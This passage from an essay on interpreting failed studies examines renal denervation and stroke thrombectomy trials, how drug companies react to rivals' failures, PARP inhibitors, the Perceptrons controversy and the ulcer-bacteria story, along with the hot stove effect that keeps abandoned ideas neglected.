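Medtronic built its next programme, SPYRAL, around these criticisms. *Rationale and design of two randomized sham-controlled trials of catheter-based renal denervation* explains that the first SPYRAL trials aimed to control for the factors identified in the analysis of HTN-3. Doctors used a redesigned catheter and treated the branches of the kidney's arteries as well as the main vessels. Some trials took patients off their blood pressure drugs so that changes in pill-taking could not distort the result, and 24-hour blood pressure became the main endpoint. The investigators kept the sham procedure. A rival firm, ReCor Medical, ran its own sham-controlled trials of an ultrasound catheter.

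The American College of Cardiology's *Renal Denervation* (2026) gives the results in the table except for the last row, which covers the full version of the on-medication trial. That trial's 337 patients included those in the pilot.

| Trial | On blood pressure drugs? | Extra fall in systolic pressure compared with sham |
|---|---|---|
| SPYRAL off-medication pilot | No | 5.0 mmHg at 3 months |
| SPYRAL off-medication main trial | No | 3.9 mmHg at 3 months |
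| SPYRAL on-medication pilot | Yes | 7.4 mmHg at 6 months |
| RADIANCE SOLO and RADIANCE II (ultrasound) | No | 6.3 mmHg at 2 months in each, daytime only |
| RADIANCE TRIO (ultrasound) | Yes | 4.5 mmHg at 2 months, daytime only |
| SPYRAL on-medication, full trial | Yes | About 2 mmHg at 6 months, not significant |

The typical successful trial found a benefit of roughly 4 to 7 mmHg, which is worth having. Bhatt and colleagues had justified their 5 mmHg threshold by citing drug trials in which reductions of 2 to 5 mmHg were associated with less cardiovascular disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the Medtronic and ReCor systems in November 2023, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, agreed to cover the procedure in October 2025.

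The full on-medication trial in the last row used a better catheter and better-trained doctors, but found almost the same 24-hour advantage as HTN-3. *Renal denervation by radiofrequency in patients with hypertension* (2024) pooled sham-controlled trials and also found a small effect, about 2.5 mmHg over 24 hours and 5 mmHg in the office. The office figure is less than a sixth of what HTN-2 reported.

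HTN-3 and the later trials may not disagree. *Recent Advances in Renal Denervation Therapy* (2025) gives the result of the main off-medication trial as 4.0 mmHg, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.2. That differs from the 24-hour result in HTN-3 by 2 mmHg, with an interval for the difference from about −2 to 6. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Researchers spent years working out why HTN-3 failed, and some of their explanations may be correct, but a true effect of 3 or 4 mmHg would account for both results without any of them.

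Another finding cited in favour of denervation is weaker than it looks. Three years after treatment in HTN-3, office blood pressure was 22.1 mmHg lower in the denervation group than in the control group after adjustment. TCTMD's *SYMPLICITY HTN-3's Late Surprise* (2022) explains that the investigators told patients after six months which procedure they had received, and 101 of the 171 sham patients then chose to have denervation. For those patients, the analysis used the six-month reading as if their blood pressure had not changed since.

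The cardiologist Ajay Kirtane, who led one of the ultrasound trials, called that "a pretty big assumption". Naomi Fisher, a hypertension specialist, noted that failure to destroy the nerves, the leading explanation for the six-month result, would not easily explain why the same patients improved so much by three years. The long-term SPYRAL results have a similar problem, since *Three-Year Durability of Radiofrequency Renal Denervation* (2026) acknowledges that many sham patients crossed over and that the investigators had to estimate what their blood pressure would otherwise have been.

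The companies that left denervation in 2014 were right that the treatment they had invested in, which was supposed to lower blood pressure by 30 mmHg, did not exist. But the trial did not show that cutting these nerves does nothing, because its confidence interval for office blood pressure still included an advantage of almost 7 mmHg.

### Clot removal after a stroke

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery that supplies the brain. The standard treatment in 2013 was alteplase, a clot-dissolving drug that doctors inject into a vein within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms. It often fails to clear the largest arteries, so doctors had begun to pass a catheter up to the blockage and remove the clot or treat it directly. In early 2013, three randomized trials of this approach, IMS III, SYNTHESIS and MR RESCUE, appeared in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and none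 found a benefit. Less than two years later, a Dutch trial called MR CLEAN found a large benefit, and four more trials published in 2015 had similar results.

| Trial | Scan had to confirm a blocked large artery? | Stent retrievers in the clot-removal group | Independent after 90 days, clot removal against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS III | No | At most 14 of 434 patients | 41% against 39% |
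| SYNTHESIS | No | 23 of 181 patients | 42% against 46% |
| MR RESCUE | Yes | None | 19% against 20% |
| MR CLEAN | Yes | 82% | 33% against 19% |
| ESCAPE | Yes | 86% | 53% against 29% |
| EXTEND-IA | Yes | All who had clot removal | 71% against 40% |
| SWIFT PRIME | Yes | All who had clot removal | 60% against 36% |
| REVASCAT | Yes | All who had clot removal | 44% against 28% |

The first weakness of the 2013 trials was their choice of patients. IMS III selected most patients by the severity of their symptoms, and fewer than half had a scan of their blood vessels beforehand. When doctors inserted a catheter in patients assigned to clot removal, they found nothing they could treat in about one in five. SYNTHESIS accepted patients with very mild strokes, who usually recover well anyway.

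The outcomes in the control groups fit this explanation. In IMS III, 39% of control patients ended up independent, compared with 19% in MR CLEAN. Every patient in MR CLEAN had a confirmed blockage of a large artery, which makes recovery less likely. Comparing treated groups across trials is therefore misleading. Only MR CLEAN showed that the treatment worked, yet 33% of its treated patients ended up independent, compared with 41% in IMS III.

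The second weakness was the equipment. Most doctors in the 2013 trials used early devices or delivered clot-dissolving drugs through the catheter. Later trials relied on the stent retriever, a mesh tube that opens inside the clot, grips it and pulls it out. Stroke researchers, unlike those in HTN-3, could check on a scan whether the treatment had reopened the artery. Doctors restored good blood flow in about 40% of treated patients in IMS III and 27% in MR RESCUE, compared with 59% in MR CLEAN and 86% in EXTEND-IA. This is strong evidence that the earlier trials tested a poor version of the treatment.

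SYNTHESIS also made an unfair comparison. Patients in its clot-removal group did not get the standard injection of alteplase into a vein, although most received the drug through the catheter, and their treatment began about an hour later than the control group's. The trial tested whether catheter treatment could replace the injection, while most patients in the later trials had both. Different endpoints explain little of the difference in results. MR CLEAN used a measure that counts improvement at every level of disability, which is more sensitive than counting only the patients who become independent. But it also found a clear benefit on the simpler count.

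Delay is the weakest explanation for the failure of the 2013 trials. Critics complained that doctors had started too late, and brain tissue does die quickly without blood. MR RESCUE was slow, averaging 6 hours 21 minutes from the stroke to the procedure. But the average was about 3.5 hours in IMS III, and the typical SYNTHESIS patient waited 3 hours 45 minutes. In MR CLEAN, which succeeded, the typical wait was 4 hours 20 minutes. Faster treatment helps individual patients, but delay can't explain why IMS III and SYNTHESIS failed and MR CLEAN did not.

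### Why the successful trials were already under way

Researchers never stopped testing clot removal, even after negative results came out in February 2013. The French trial THRACE had been enrolling since June 2010 and MR CLEAN since the end of that year. EXTEND-IA, REVASCAT and SWIFT PRIME started in the second half of 2012, and ESCAPE enrolled its first patients in the same month the negative results came out. If funders or ethics committees had treated those results as final, they would have shut down the trials that were about to settle the question.

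Slow enrolment was one cause of the trouble. MR RESCUE took eight years to enrol 118 patients, and its devices became outdated during that time. IMS III enrolled about two patients per hospital per year. With numbers that low, doctors were probably treating many of the most promising candidates outside the trial, where nobody could be assigned to the control group.

Dutch payment rules made this much harder. From 2013 the country's basic health insurance paid for clot removal only if the patient was in the trial, so hospitals that wanted to offer it had a strong reason to enrol people. MR CLEAN recruited 500 patients at 16 hospitals in a little over three years, or nine to ten per hospital per year. The rule explains only part of this, since the trial had already been recruiting for two years when it took effect. But it is a good model for treatments that doctors already believe in but nobody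 has proved, because it lets patients have the treatment while ensuring that each case adds to the evidence.

### Explanations made after the fact

One objection to all five checks is that a motivated researcher can find a flaw in any study, because no trial has perfect delivery, ideal patients and the latest equipment. If any flaw were enough to excuse a negative result, no study could count against an idea.

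Renal denervation shows that the worry is reasonable. Soon after the HTN-3 results came out, a cardiologist who had not worked on the trial told MDedge that researchers needed to make sure they were "denervating effectively". Before the results, hardly anyone had said that the trial's doctors were doing the procedure badly, and Medtronic representatives had supervised it. *Predictors of blood pressure response in the SYMPLICITY HTN-3 trial* (2015), the full report of Kandzari's analysis, acknowledges this and calls its findings "hypothesis-generating".

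It helps to ask who identified the flaw and when. In the stroke case, the evidence is excellent. SWIFT, a randomized trial published in 2012, compared a stent retriever with an older device in 113 patients. The stent retriever reopened the artery without causing a brain haemorrhage in 61% of patients, against 24% for the older device. Two European medical societies had also warned about the design of such trials before the negative results appeared. The most convincing evidence is that the people who designed MR CLEAN decided to require proof of a blocked artery in 2010, more than two years before the failure, so they could not have been making excuses for it.

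In the denervation case, the flaws people named beforehand were mostly in the early positive trials, which lacked blinding and a sham procedure and relied too much on office blood pressure readings. HTN-3 fixed these flaws, and the effect nearly disappeared, as the sceptics had predicted. The main explanations for HTN-3's failure came later, so they deserved less weight in 2014, though they were reasonable grounds for another trial.

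An explanation of a negative result should also fit the earlier successes. If single-electrode catheters destroy too few nerves to lower blood pressure, then something else must have caused the 32 mmHg fall in HTN-2, and HTN-2 can't be used as evidence for denervation. Some defenders of denervation wanted to blame the catheter and still count HTN-2 as evidence. Stroke researchers didn't have this problem, because the older devices had never succeeded in a randomized trial against standard treatment.

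The best test of an explanation is a fair new study that repairs the flaw. Repeating HTN-3 without the sham procedure would probably bring back the 30 mmHg drop, but it wouldn't be a fair test. The SPYRAL investigators kept the sham, which is the main reason to believe their results. However, they simultaneously changed the catheter, the treatment of branch arteries, the endpoint and, in some trials, the type of patient, so we can't tell from their success which flaws had mattered. Taking patients off their drugs also tests the biology more cleanly than it tests the treatment's value to people who will keep taking them.

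The redesigned stroke trials also had weaknesses. Patients and their doctors knew who had undergone clot removal, and several trials stopped early after MR CLEAN reported its results, which tends to exaggerate a benefit. Two smaller trials, THERAPY and PISTE, found favourable trends that were not significant. But when reviewers pooled the three negative trials of 2013 with the five positive ones, clot removal still raised the odds of independence by 71%, with an interval from 18% to 149%, so the evidence of benefit does not depend on explaining away the negative trials.

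When the repaired study also fails, researchers are again tempted to blame the way it was run. After the full SPYRAL on-medication trial missed its main endpoint, its investigators pointed to extra medication in the sham group and disruption from the COVID-19 pandemic. Both explanations are plausible, but changes in medication were also one of the main explanations for HTN-3's failure, and the new programme was supposed to control for them. If a problem persists in a trial designed to remove it, it may be a normal part of using the treatment that patients outside trials will also face.

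A team can guard against much of this by writing down, before it sees any results, what would count as adequate delivery. For a stroke trial, that might be good blood flow in at least 60% of treated patients. If the treatment meets that standard and patients do no better, the team can't blame poor delivery. If it falls short, poor delivery is a legitimate explanation, and the next trial has a definite target. This was not possible for renal denervation in 2014, because no practical test could show during the procedure whether the nerves had been destroyed. Developing such a test might have been a better use of the next few million dollars than another large trial.

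## Whether one failure counts against related projects

Covidien left renal denervation in the same month that its rival Medtronic announced a failed trial. A failure like Medtronic's should lower confidence in a related project only if whatever caused the failure could affect that project too.

### What two projects share

Two drug projects can share a *target* (the molecule in the body that the drugs act on), a *mechanism* (how acting on that molecule is supposed to help), a patient population, or only a name.

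Suppose a trial fails because the drug damages patients' livers. If blocking the target causes the damage, every drug that blocks that target has the same problem. If the damage comes from the drug's effect on some other molecule, a chemically different drug may be safe. Both situations are common. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, cites a review of 142 AstraZeneca projects in which about half of the safety failures in clinical trials were related to the drug's main target and the rest to its effects elsewhere.

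A failed study is also weaker evidence against a project with the same target when the patients differ. Researchers first tested bevacizumab, which stops new blood vessels from forming, as a cancer drug, and later found that the same action treats a common cause of blindness. Failure against cancer would have been weak evidence that the drug would fail in the eye.

Two drugs can also share a broad theory without sharing a target. In 2016 Eli Lilly's drug solanezumab failed in a large trial for Alzheimer's disease. Krieger describes it as a BACE inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces the brain's production of amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in the disease. In fact solanezumab is an antibody that binds to amyloid the brain has already made. Its failure was evidence against the theory that lowering amyloid helps patients, which BACE inhibitors also depend on, but not against BACE as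 a way of lowering it. (Several BACE inhibitors later failed in their own trials.)

A hypothetical example shows how much a shared mechanism matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that blocking a certain enzyme helps patients with a certain cancer. If it helps, any drug that blocks the enzyme has a 60% chance of a successful trial. If it doesn't, the chance is 5%. Before any trials, a second drug that blocks the enzyme has a 32.5% chance of success. If the first drug fails, that falls to 21%. But if there was only a 10% chance that the first drug blocked the enzyme, its failure lowers the second drug's chance to just 31.7%. It's therefore worth checking first whether the failed drug blocked the enzyme.

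### How drug companies react to a rival's failure

Krieger studied 10,639 projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first real test of whether a drug works. Each project was one drug for one disease. He counted two projects as sharing a technology if their drugs had the same effect on the same target, and as sharing a market if they were for the same disease.

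He used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group that receives some news with the change over the same period in a group that doesn't. For each quarter, he checked whether a company had ended its project and whether a related project had failed in the previous two quarters. He then compared projects that had a recent related failure with projects of the same age and in the same disease area that didn't.

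Krieger reports that companies ended their own projects at a 23% higher rate after a project using the same technology failed, in any disease, but the coefficient in his results, 0.274, corresponds to a rate about 32% higher. The effect is much larger when he separates the failures by disease.

| What the failed project shared | Change in the rate of termination |
|---|---|
| Technology and disease | 109% higher |
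| Technology only | 17% higher |
| Disease only | No significant change |

Two similar drugs may fail at about the same time, each in its own trial, which could make it look as if one failure led the other company to end its project. Krieger found no rise in terminations before the rival's news. He also repeated the analysis on projects in their first six quarters, when most companies would not yet have had their own results, since the median phase II trial lasts ten quarters. The effect of a failure in the same disease was about as large as in the main analysis. The smaller effect of a failure in another disease was no longer significant, so it is less certain.

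Companies officially ended only 1.2% of projects in an average quarter. Even when the most closely related failure more than doubles that rate for half a year, about 95% of projects officially continue. One failure that did affect related projects was that of Incyte's cancer drug epacadostat, which blocks an enzyme called IDO, in a large trial in 2018. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO inhibitor, citing epacadostat's failure, and Bristol-Myers ended three trials of an IDO inhibitor it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

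Krieger estimates that if companies had not learned from each other's failures, they would have ended 129 fewer projects, about 5% of the total, and kept phase II projects running for a combined 1,683 more quarters. At $13 million for a typical ten-quarter trial, those quarters would have cost $2.2 billion, which companies instead saved or moved elsewhere.

None of this shows that the companies were wrong, and Krieger writes that his estimates "cannot reveal whether additional terminations are wise choices". Only about 16% of drugs that enter phase II reach approval, so most of the abandoned projects would have failed anyway, and stopping them sooner saved money. Some of the pattern also looks sensible. Companies reacted most to the most similar failures, and those with drugs already in phase III, the large final trials, did not react to phase II failures.

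When a drug with the same technology failed in a different disease, the rate of termination rose by about 85% for projects with few remaining rivals using that technology, but only by about 7%, which was not significant, for projects with many. Krieger's explanation is that companies with many rivals can wait for more results. Responding this way makes sense for each company, but it is worrying that a single failure does the most damage to ideas that few people are testing.

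Finding out whether companies stop too often would require grading their decisions. Krieger tried this in an earlier version of the work, according to MIT Sloan's *How can companies learn from competitors’ R&D failures?*, but called his system "inherently crude". Wrongly abandoning one drug can also prevent the development of others. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, find that novel drug candidates are more likely than incremental ones to inspire later, successful drugs with similar molecules.

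### Iniparib, a PARP inhibitor in name only

PARP enzymes help cells repair breaks in one strand of their DNA. Cells with a faulty BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene are bad at repairing breaks in both strands, so blocking PARP can leave them with more damage than they can survive, while healthy cells cope. Two laboratory papers demonstrated this in 2005. Four years later, AstraZeneca's PARP inhibitor olaparib had dramatic results in an early trial of patients with BRCA mutations, according to *PARP Inhibitors Bounce Back* (Garber, 2013).

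Some researchers then hoped that PARP inhibitors would also work in triple-negative breast cancer, an especially lethal type whose cells often seem to have similar repair defects. The leading candidate was Sanofi's iniparib. In a phase II trial of 123 patients, published in January 2011, adding iniparib to chemotherapy roughly doubled the time before the cancer progressed. On 27 January, Sanofi announced that the phase III trial had failed, as CURE reported in *Negative PARP inhibitor trial raises questions and dampens hope*.

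That trial was less negative than its reputation suggests. *Phase III study of iniparib plus gemcitabine and carboplatin* (O'Shaughnessy, Hellerstedt and colleagues, 2014) reports that among 519 patients, the death rate was 12% lower with iniparib (confidence interval from 31% lower to 12% higher). The rate of progression or death was 21% lower, with a p-value of 0.027. That would usually count as significant, but it didn't meet the criterion the investigators had set in advance for a trial with two main endpoints. Patients in the control group could also switch to iniparib when their cancer progressed, which may have hidden some effect on survival.

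The size of iniparib's benefit was irrelevant to the other PARP inhibitors, though. *Iniparib nonselectively modifies cysteine-containing proteins in tumor cells* (2012) compared iniparib with drugs known to block PARP. Those drugs blocked the enzyme in cells and killed tumour cells with faulty BRCA genes, but iniparib did neither. *Failure of iniparib to inhibit poly(ADP-Ribose) polymerase in vitro* (2012) describes similar tests against the inhibitors olaparib and veliparib, and concludes that iniparib's effects "should not be used to guide decisions about other PARP inhibitors". Since the other drugs worked in the same experiments, a faulty test can't explain the result.

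By then, cancer researchers already seemed to be giving up on the whole class of PARP inhibitors after iniparib failed. This dismayed Scott Kaufmann, who studies PARP at the Mayo Clinic, according to *Drug Candidates Derailed in Case of Mistaken Identity* (Ledford, 2012). Philip Jones, who had led a chemistry team working on PARP inhibitors at Merck, told Garber that insiders had recognised "very early on" that iniparib wasn't a real PARP inhibitor. He said this after the laboratory results were out, so it's hard to know how widely people held that view in January 2011. But the experiments that settled the matter used cells and mice, and researchers could have run them before a trial with 519 patients.

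### What happened to olaparib

In December 2011, AstraZeneca stopped developing olaparib for ovarian cancer and wrote off $285 million. The timing doesn't fit well with blaming iniparib for this decision as well, because some months after iniparib failed, AstraZeneca (2011) still named ovarian cancer in a press release as the first focus of a possible phase III programme. In its December announcement, AstraZeneca (2011) said it was stopping because it did not expect olaparib to extend patients' lives and had failed to find a suitable dose in tablet form. The announcement doesn't mention iniparib, although a press release is weak evidence of what managers were thinking.

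The survival data came from Study 19, in which 265 women took olaparib or a placebo after chemotherapy had shrunk their recurrent ovarian cancer. Olaparib cut the rate of progression or death, the trial's main endpoint, by 65%. But *Olaparib maintenance therapy in platinum-sensitive relapsed ovarian cancer* (2012) reports that when 38% of the women had died, the death rate was only 6% lower with olaparib, with a confidence interval from 37% lower to 39% higher.

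This result was inconclusive. The investigators had chosen the size of the trial to measure progression, not survival. If olaparib really lowers the death rate by 27%, an interim analysis with an interval that wide had only about a one-in-three chance of reaching the usual 5% significance level. It had about a 4% chance of meeting the much stricter threshold the investigators had set for such an early look. The data could barely distinguish a useful benefit from none, but AstraZeneca concluded that a survival benefit was "unlikely".

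Olaparib had other disappointing results. In another phase II trial in ovarian cancer, it delayed progression no better than the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin. It also shrank no tumours in 16 patients with triple-negative breast cancer who lacked BRCA mutations. That sample was so small that a drug with a 10% response rate would have produced no responses 19% of the time. But unlike iniparib's failure, this result was evidence about PARP inhibition in that population, and it was a fair reason to doubt the plan to treat breast cancer more widely.

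Other companies are harder to judge because they had seen the results for both drugs. Garber reports that after December 2011 companies cancelled planned trials, and that Pfizer and Merck licensed their PARP inhibitors to the small firms Clovis and Tesaro. Andrew Allen of Clovis said the field "kind of evaporated". His company regarded the iniparib data as irrelevant to the class, so it could take on a drug that a larger company no longer wanted.

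The analysis that revived olaparib grouped the patients in Study 19 by whether they had a BRCA mutation. Women could join the trial without knowing their BRCA status, so the researchers determined it later from records and stored samples. About half had a mutation, and in that group the median time to progression was 11.2 months with olaparib and 4.3 months with the placebo. In *Olaparib maintenance therapy in patients with platinum-sensitive relapsed serous ovarian cancer*, Ledermann, Harter and colleagues (2014) call the analysis retrospective but preplanned.

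The subgroup result from Study 19 is more trustworthy than most that are used to rescue a failed trial. The study had met its main endpoint, the investigators had planned the analysis, and laboratory work had predicted since 2005 that women with a mutation would benefit most. Olaparib also delayed progression in women without a mutation, though by less.

AstraZeneca restarted the programme in 2013, but experts still disagreed about the evidence. Pink Sheet (2014) reports that FDA advisers voted 11 to 2 that the data did not support accelerated approval of olaparib as maintenance treatment, the use tested in Study 19. According to 1stOncology, European approval of that use for patients with BRCA mutations was announced on 18 December 2014. The next day, the FDA approved the drug for a different use, in women with inherited BRCA mutations who had already had at least three rounds of chemotherapy.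 *FDA Approval Summary* (2015) reports that this decision relied on a separate 137-patient trial with no control group.

AstraZeneca's doubt about survival was also more reasonable than the drug's later success suggests. *Overall survival in patients with platinum-sensitive recurrent serous ovarian cancer* (Ledermann, Harter and colleagues, 2016) reported a death rate 27% lower with olaparib after more than five years of follow-up, and 38% lower in women with BRCA mutations, but the overall result missed the threshold for significance. A later phase III trial in women with BRCA mutations narrowly missed significance. Median survival was 51.7 months on olaparib and 38.8 on placebo (p = 0.054), according to *Olaparib tablets as maintenance therapy in patients with platinum-sensitive relapsed ovarian cancer*. Of the placebo group, 38% later took a PARP inhibitor, which probably narrowed the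 gap.

Jonathan Ledermann, who led Study 19, told Garber that stopping was "such a big mistake". He had a stake in the drug, but the evidence available in December 2011 supports him. The trial had shown a large benefit on the main endpoint and an inconclusive result on survival, and the planned BRCA analysis would cost very little compared with a new trial. The tablet problem was a good reason to delay phase III, but ending the programme before doing the BRCA analysis looks like premature abandonment, even if the analysis had found nothing.

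### Perceptrons and neural networks

A mathematical proof can also set off this kind of reaction, just as a failed trial can. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about a simple type of neural network that Frank Rosenblatt had developed in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights.

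A perceptron of this kind cannot compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the threshold $\theta$. When both inputs are off, the total is 0 and the output should be 0, so $\theta \geq 0$. When only one input is on, the output should be 1, so $w_1 > \theta$ and $w_2 > \theta$. Adding these gives

$$w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta \geq \theta$$

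With both inputs on, the total is therefore above the threshold, and the perceptron outputs 1 instead of 0. No choice of weights avoids this, so training cannot fix it.

Minsky and Papert's own results were more general. They studied perceptrons whose inputs come from fixed detectors, each of which depends on some of the points in an image. XOR is the smallest case of parity, the problem of determining whether the number of active points is odd. They proved that a perceptron can solve parity only if at least one of its detectors depends on all the points. They also proved that a perceptron whose detectors are each limited to some fixed number of points can't determine whether a figure is in one piece, once the image is large enough.

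The proofs are correct, but they apply only to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. A second layer solves XOR. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third outputs 1 if the first is active and the second isn't. Minsky and Papert knew that networks could have more layers. They suspected that extending perceptrons this way would be "sterile", but they had no theorem to support that judgement.

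People nevertheless took the book as a judgment on neural networks in general. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, describes how people came to take the proofs as showing that further progress was impossible and that researchers had to abandon the approach. He attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which tried to build intelligence out of explicit rules and symbols and had its own funding and authorities. On his account, the proofs were only part of the reason symbolic AI won, and its success also helped to establish what people thought the proofs meant.

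The dates partly support Olazaran, since the controversy he studies began in the late 1950s, about ten years before *Perceptrons* was published. Money probably mattered too. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, Olazaran quotes a US Navy research official as saying that another defence agency spent more on symbolic AI than the Navy spent on Rosenblatt. Papert, who has a leading role in the standard history, made fun of it in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, writing of its "fairytale resonances".

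The best evidence for Olazaran's view comes from the revival of neural networks in the late 1980s. The theorems hadn't changed, but researchers now read them correctly, as limits on single-layer networks only. The revival also depended on backpropagation, a practical way of training several layers, which was not in general use in 1969. Computers were also slow at the time, and one commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that early neural networks would have needed unaffordable amounts of silicon even with the right training method.

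The book probably hastened the decline and gave researchers a respectable reason to leave, but it is unlikely to have caused the decline alone. Nobody can say how many would have stayed if Minsky and Papert had never written it.

A proof states its assumptions, so its relevance to another project is easier to check than that of a clinical trial. A researcher working on a multilayer network in 1969 could have seen that the theorems in *Perceptrons* did not cover it. The lack of a good training method for such networks was a much better reason for pessimism, but researchers could work on that problem.

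## How a whole field can stop testing an idea

When one company drops a drug, another can pick it up, as Clovis and Tesaro did with PARP inhibitors. The risk is greater when everyone drops an idea, because then nobody produces the results that could show the decision was wrong. The best-known example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which researchers neglected for decades, though probably not because of the one negative study blamed for it.

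### Palmer's study of 1,180 people

For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid, stress or a mixture of causes. A rival theory, dating from the 1870s, blamed bacteria. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria living in stomach tissue from 1,180 people. About a fifth of these people were healthy, and the rest had digestive complaints.

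In the standard account, this study stopped research on the bacterial theory for more than two decades. Then in 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed spiral bacteria in a routine stomach biopsy. He and Barry Marshall, a doctor training in gastroenterology, grew the organism, *Helicobacter pylori*, and linked it to ulcers. It turned out to be their major cause, and Warren and Marshall shared a Nobel Prize in 2005. Marshall and three co-authors later wrote that Palmer's words left the study of stomach bacteria "as if frozen in ice", a passage that Radomski and colleagues quote.

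More than half of Americans probably carried the bacterium in the 1950s, so Palmer would have found it in hundreds of his subjects if his method had been sound. He used haematoxylin and eosin, an ordinary tissue stain that leaves these bacteria hard to see, whereas a silver stain makes them obvious. In his Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter*, Warren (2005) recalls that the bacteria were just a thin blue line on his first slide, which had the ordinary stain. His colleagues couldn't see them until he stained the tissue with silver.

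The size of Palmer's sample made the study look stronger than it was, since examining more people doesn't help if the method misses the bacteria in all of them. A careful reader in 1954 could have suspected that it had. In 1940, Freedberg and Barron had found spiral bacteria in about 40% of the stomach specimens they examined and stressed the need for a silver stain. Palmer cited their paper. Chance can't explain a drop from 40% to none in 1,180, so either the earlier bacteria were contamination, as Palmer concluded, or his method had missed them. He could easily have checked by staining some of his specimens again with silver.

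### What researchers published before Palmer

Radomski and colleagues asked whether much research remained for Palmer to stop. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for English-language articles from 1943 to 1953 indexed under the causes of peptic ulcer (an ulcer of the stomach or the first part of the intestine). They obtained 162 relevant papers, searched the text for words containing "bacter" or "spiroch" (spirochaetes are a type of spiral bacteria), and read each match in context.

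Only four of the 162 papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the theory in any detail. By comparison, 145 contained the word "acid" or a word built from it. Radomski and colleagues then searched PubMed more broadly, counting papers that mentioned peptic ulcer together with various other terms in the decade before Palmer's study and the decade after.

| Papers mentioning peptic ulcer and | 1943–1953 | 1954–1964 |
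|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | 10 | 13 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 8 |
| Acid | 71 | 136 |
| Vagotomy (cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid) | 234 | 205 |
| All papers mentioning peptic ulcer | 2,579 | 3,251 |

The first row shows that bacteria appear in about 0.4% of ulcer papers both before and after 1954. That share should have fallen if Palmer had stopped an active line of research. Most of the ten earlier papers weren't about the theory. Some, for example, dealt with infections that follow a burst ulcer.

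The method has limits. Software had assigned the index tags for 80 of the 186 search results, so the first search may have missed some relevant papers. The researchers couldn't obtain 21 others, but even if all of them had discussed bacteria, the share would have risen only to 14%. They didn't examine work in other languages, and citation records from the period were too sparse to show how many people relied on Palmer. Since the search begins in 1943, it can't show when interest declined or whether it was ever high.

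Papers are also an imperfect record of what people might have done. Palmer may have discouraged someone who would otherwise have revived the theory in the late 1950s, and PubMed would have no record of that person. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, by all accounts successfully, but he could not publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him. Still, the evidence is good enough to reject the simple story that researchers in a thriving field gave up after reading one paper.

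Radomski and colleagues describe several earlier setbacks for the theory. In 1915 the American researcher Edward Rosenow argued that streptococci were often the original cause of ulcers. He thought they spread through the blood from infected teeth and tonsils and recommended removing these sources. Other researchers couldn't reproduce his results, and it became clear that people could have such infections and stay healthy. Meanwhile, treatments that reduced acid were helping patients. Vagotomy, which surgeons introduced in 1943, remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Ulcers also became much more common among soldiers during the Second World War, which drew attention to stress.

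Rosenow had tested one version of the bacterial theory, with the wrong microbe and the wrong route of infection. His failure was a poor reason to doubt that some other microbe, living in the stomach, could cause ulcers. Researchers kept finding bacteria in stomachs before and after Palmer's study, but they generally dismissed the bacteria as accidental or as a result of the ulcer, and hardly anyone used the findings to test the theory.

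### Whether the theory deserved more work

Dunja Šešelja, one of Radomski's co-authors, and Christian Straßer had argued earlier that the bacterial theory was still worth pursuing in the 1950s. In their view, researchers at the time had the means to answer each of the main objections. Researchers could have challenged Palmer's result with a silver stain, which laboratories already used routinely to look for the spiral bacteria that cause syphilis. Many doctors believed that nothing could live in stomach acid, but a 1925 paper had pointed out that some bacteria resist acid better than others. By the end of the 1950s, researchers also had a reason to try antibiotics, because a Belgian team had found that the drugs changed stomach chemistry in a way that suggested bacteria were active there.

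This case supports running another test, but that test might have failed. According to Warren, pathologists rarely saw well-preserved stomach tissue before about 1970, when flexible endoscopes made small, fresh biopsies routine. In older specimens, the lining usually broke down before the preservative reached it, and the bacteria disappeared. Most infected people also have no symptoms, which Warren lists as one of the major difficulties he and Marshall faced. A silver-stain survey in 1955 might therefore have found the bacteria in healthy people as well as patients, leaving their role in ulcers unclear.

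Even so, researchers seem to have abandoned the theory too early. Freedberg and Barron had reported a promising finding, and the follow-up required few resources, but hardly anyone did it. One negative study didn't cause this, though. Hardly anyone seems to have been working on the theory in the decade before Palmer's paper, so few people had any reason to check his stain.

This also helps explain why nobody corrected Palmer. Radomski and colleagues point out that when a flawed result spreads widely, more people have a chance to notice the flaw. That only helps if some of them still care about the answer. A researcher looking for stomach bacteria in 1954 would have had a strong motive to examine Palmer's method, while a surgeon busy with vagotomy would not.

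### Why a shared bad result lasts

People who underrate an option stop trying it, so they never learn that they were wrong about it. This is called the hot stove effect, and it helps explain how a field's neglect of an idea can last. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the name to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that jumps on a hot stove will never jump on any stove again, hot or cold.

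The effect also occurs in groups. If a product has poor online reviews, few people buy it, so few write the reviews that could correct an unfair score. An overrated product attracts buyers, and their reviews bring the score down. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) called this a collective hot stove effect and tested their model with an online experiment and more than 160 million ratings from sites such as Amazon and Yelp. Scientific papers can affect researchers in much the same way, since researchers choose projects partly by reading how other people's projects went.

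Denrell and March show that the bias is worst for new or risky options. It shrinks if people learn more slowly or less precisely, because a bad result then discourages them less. However, learning this way also makes them more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

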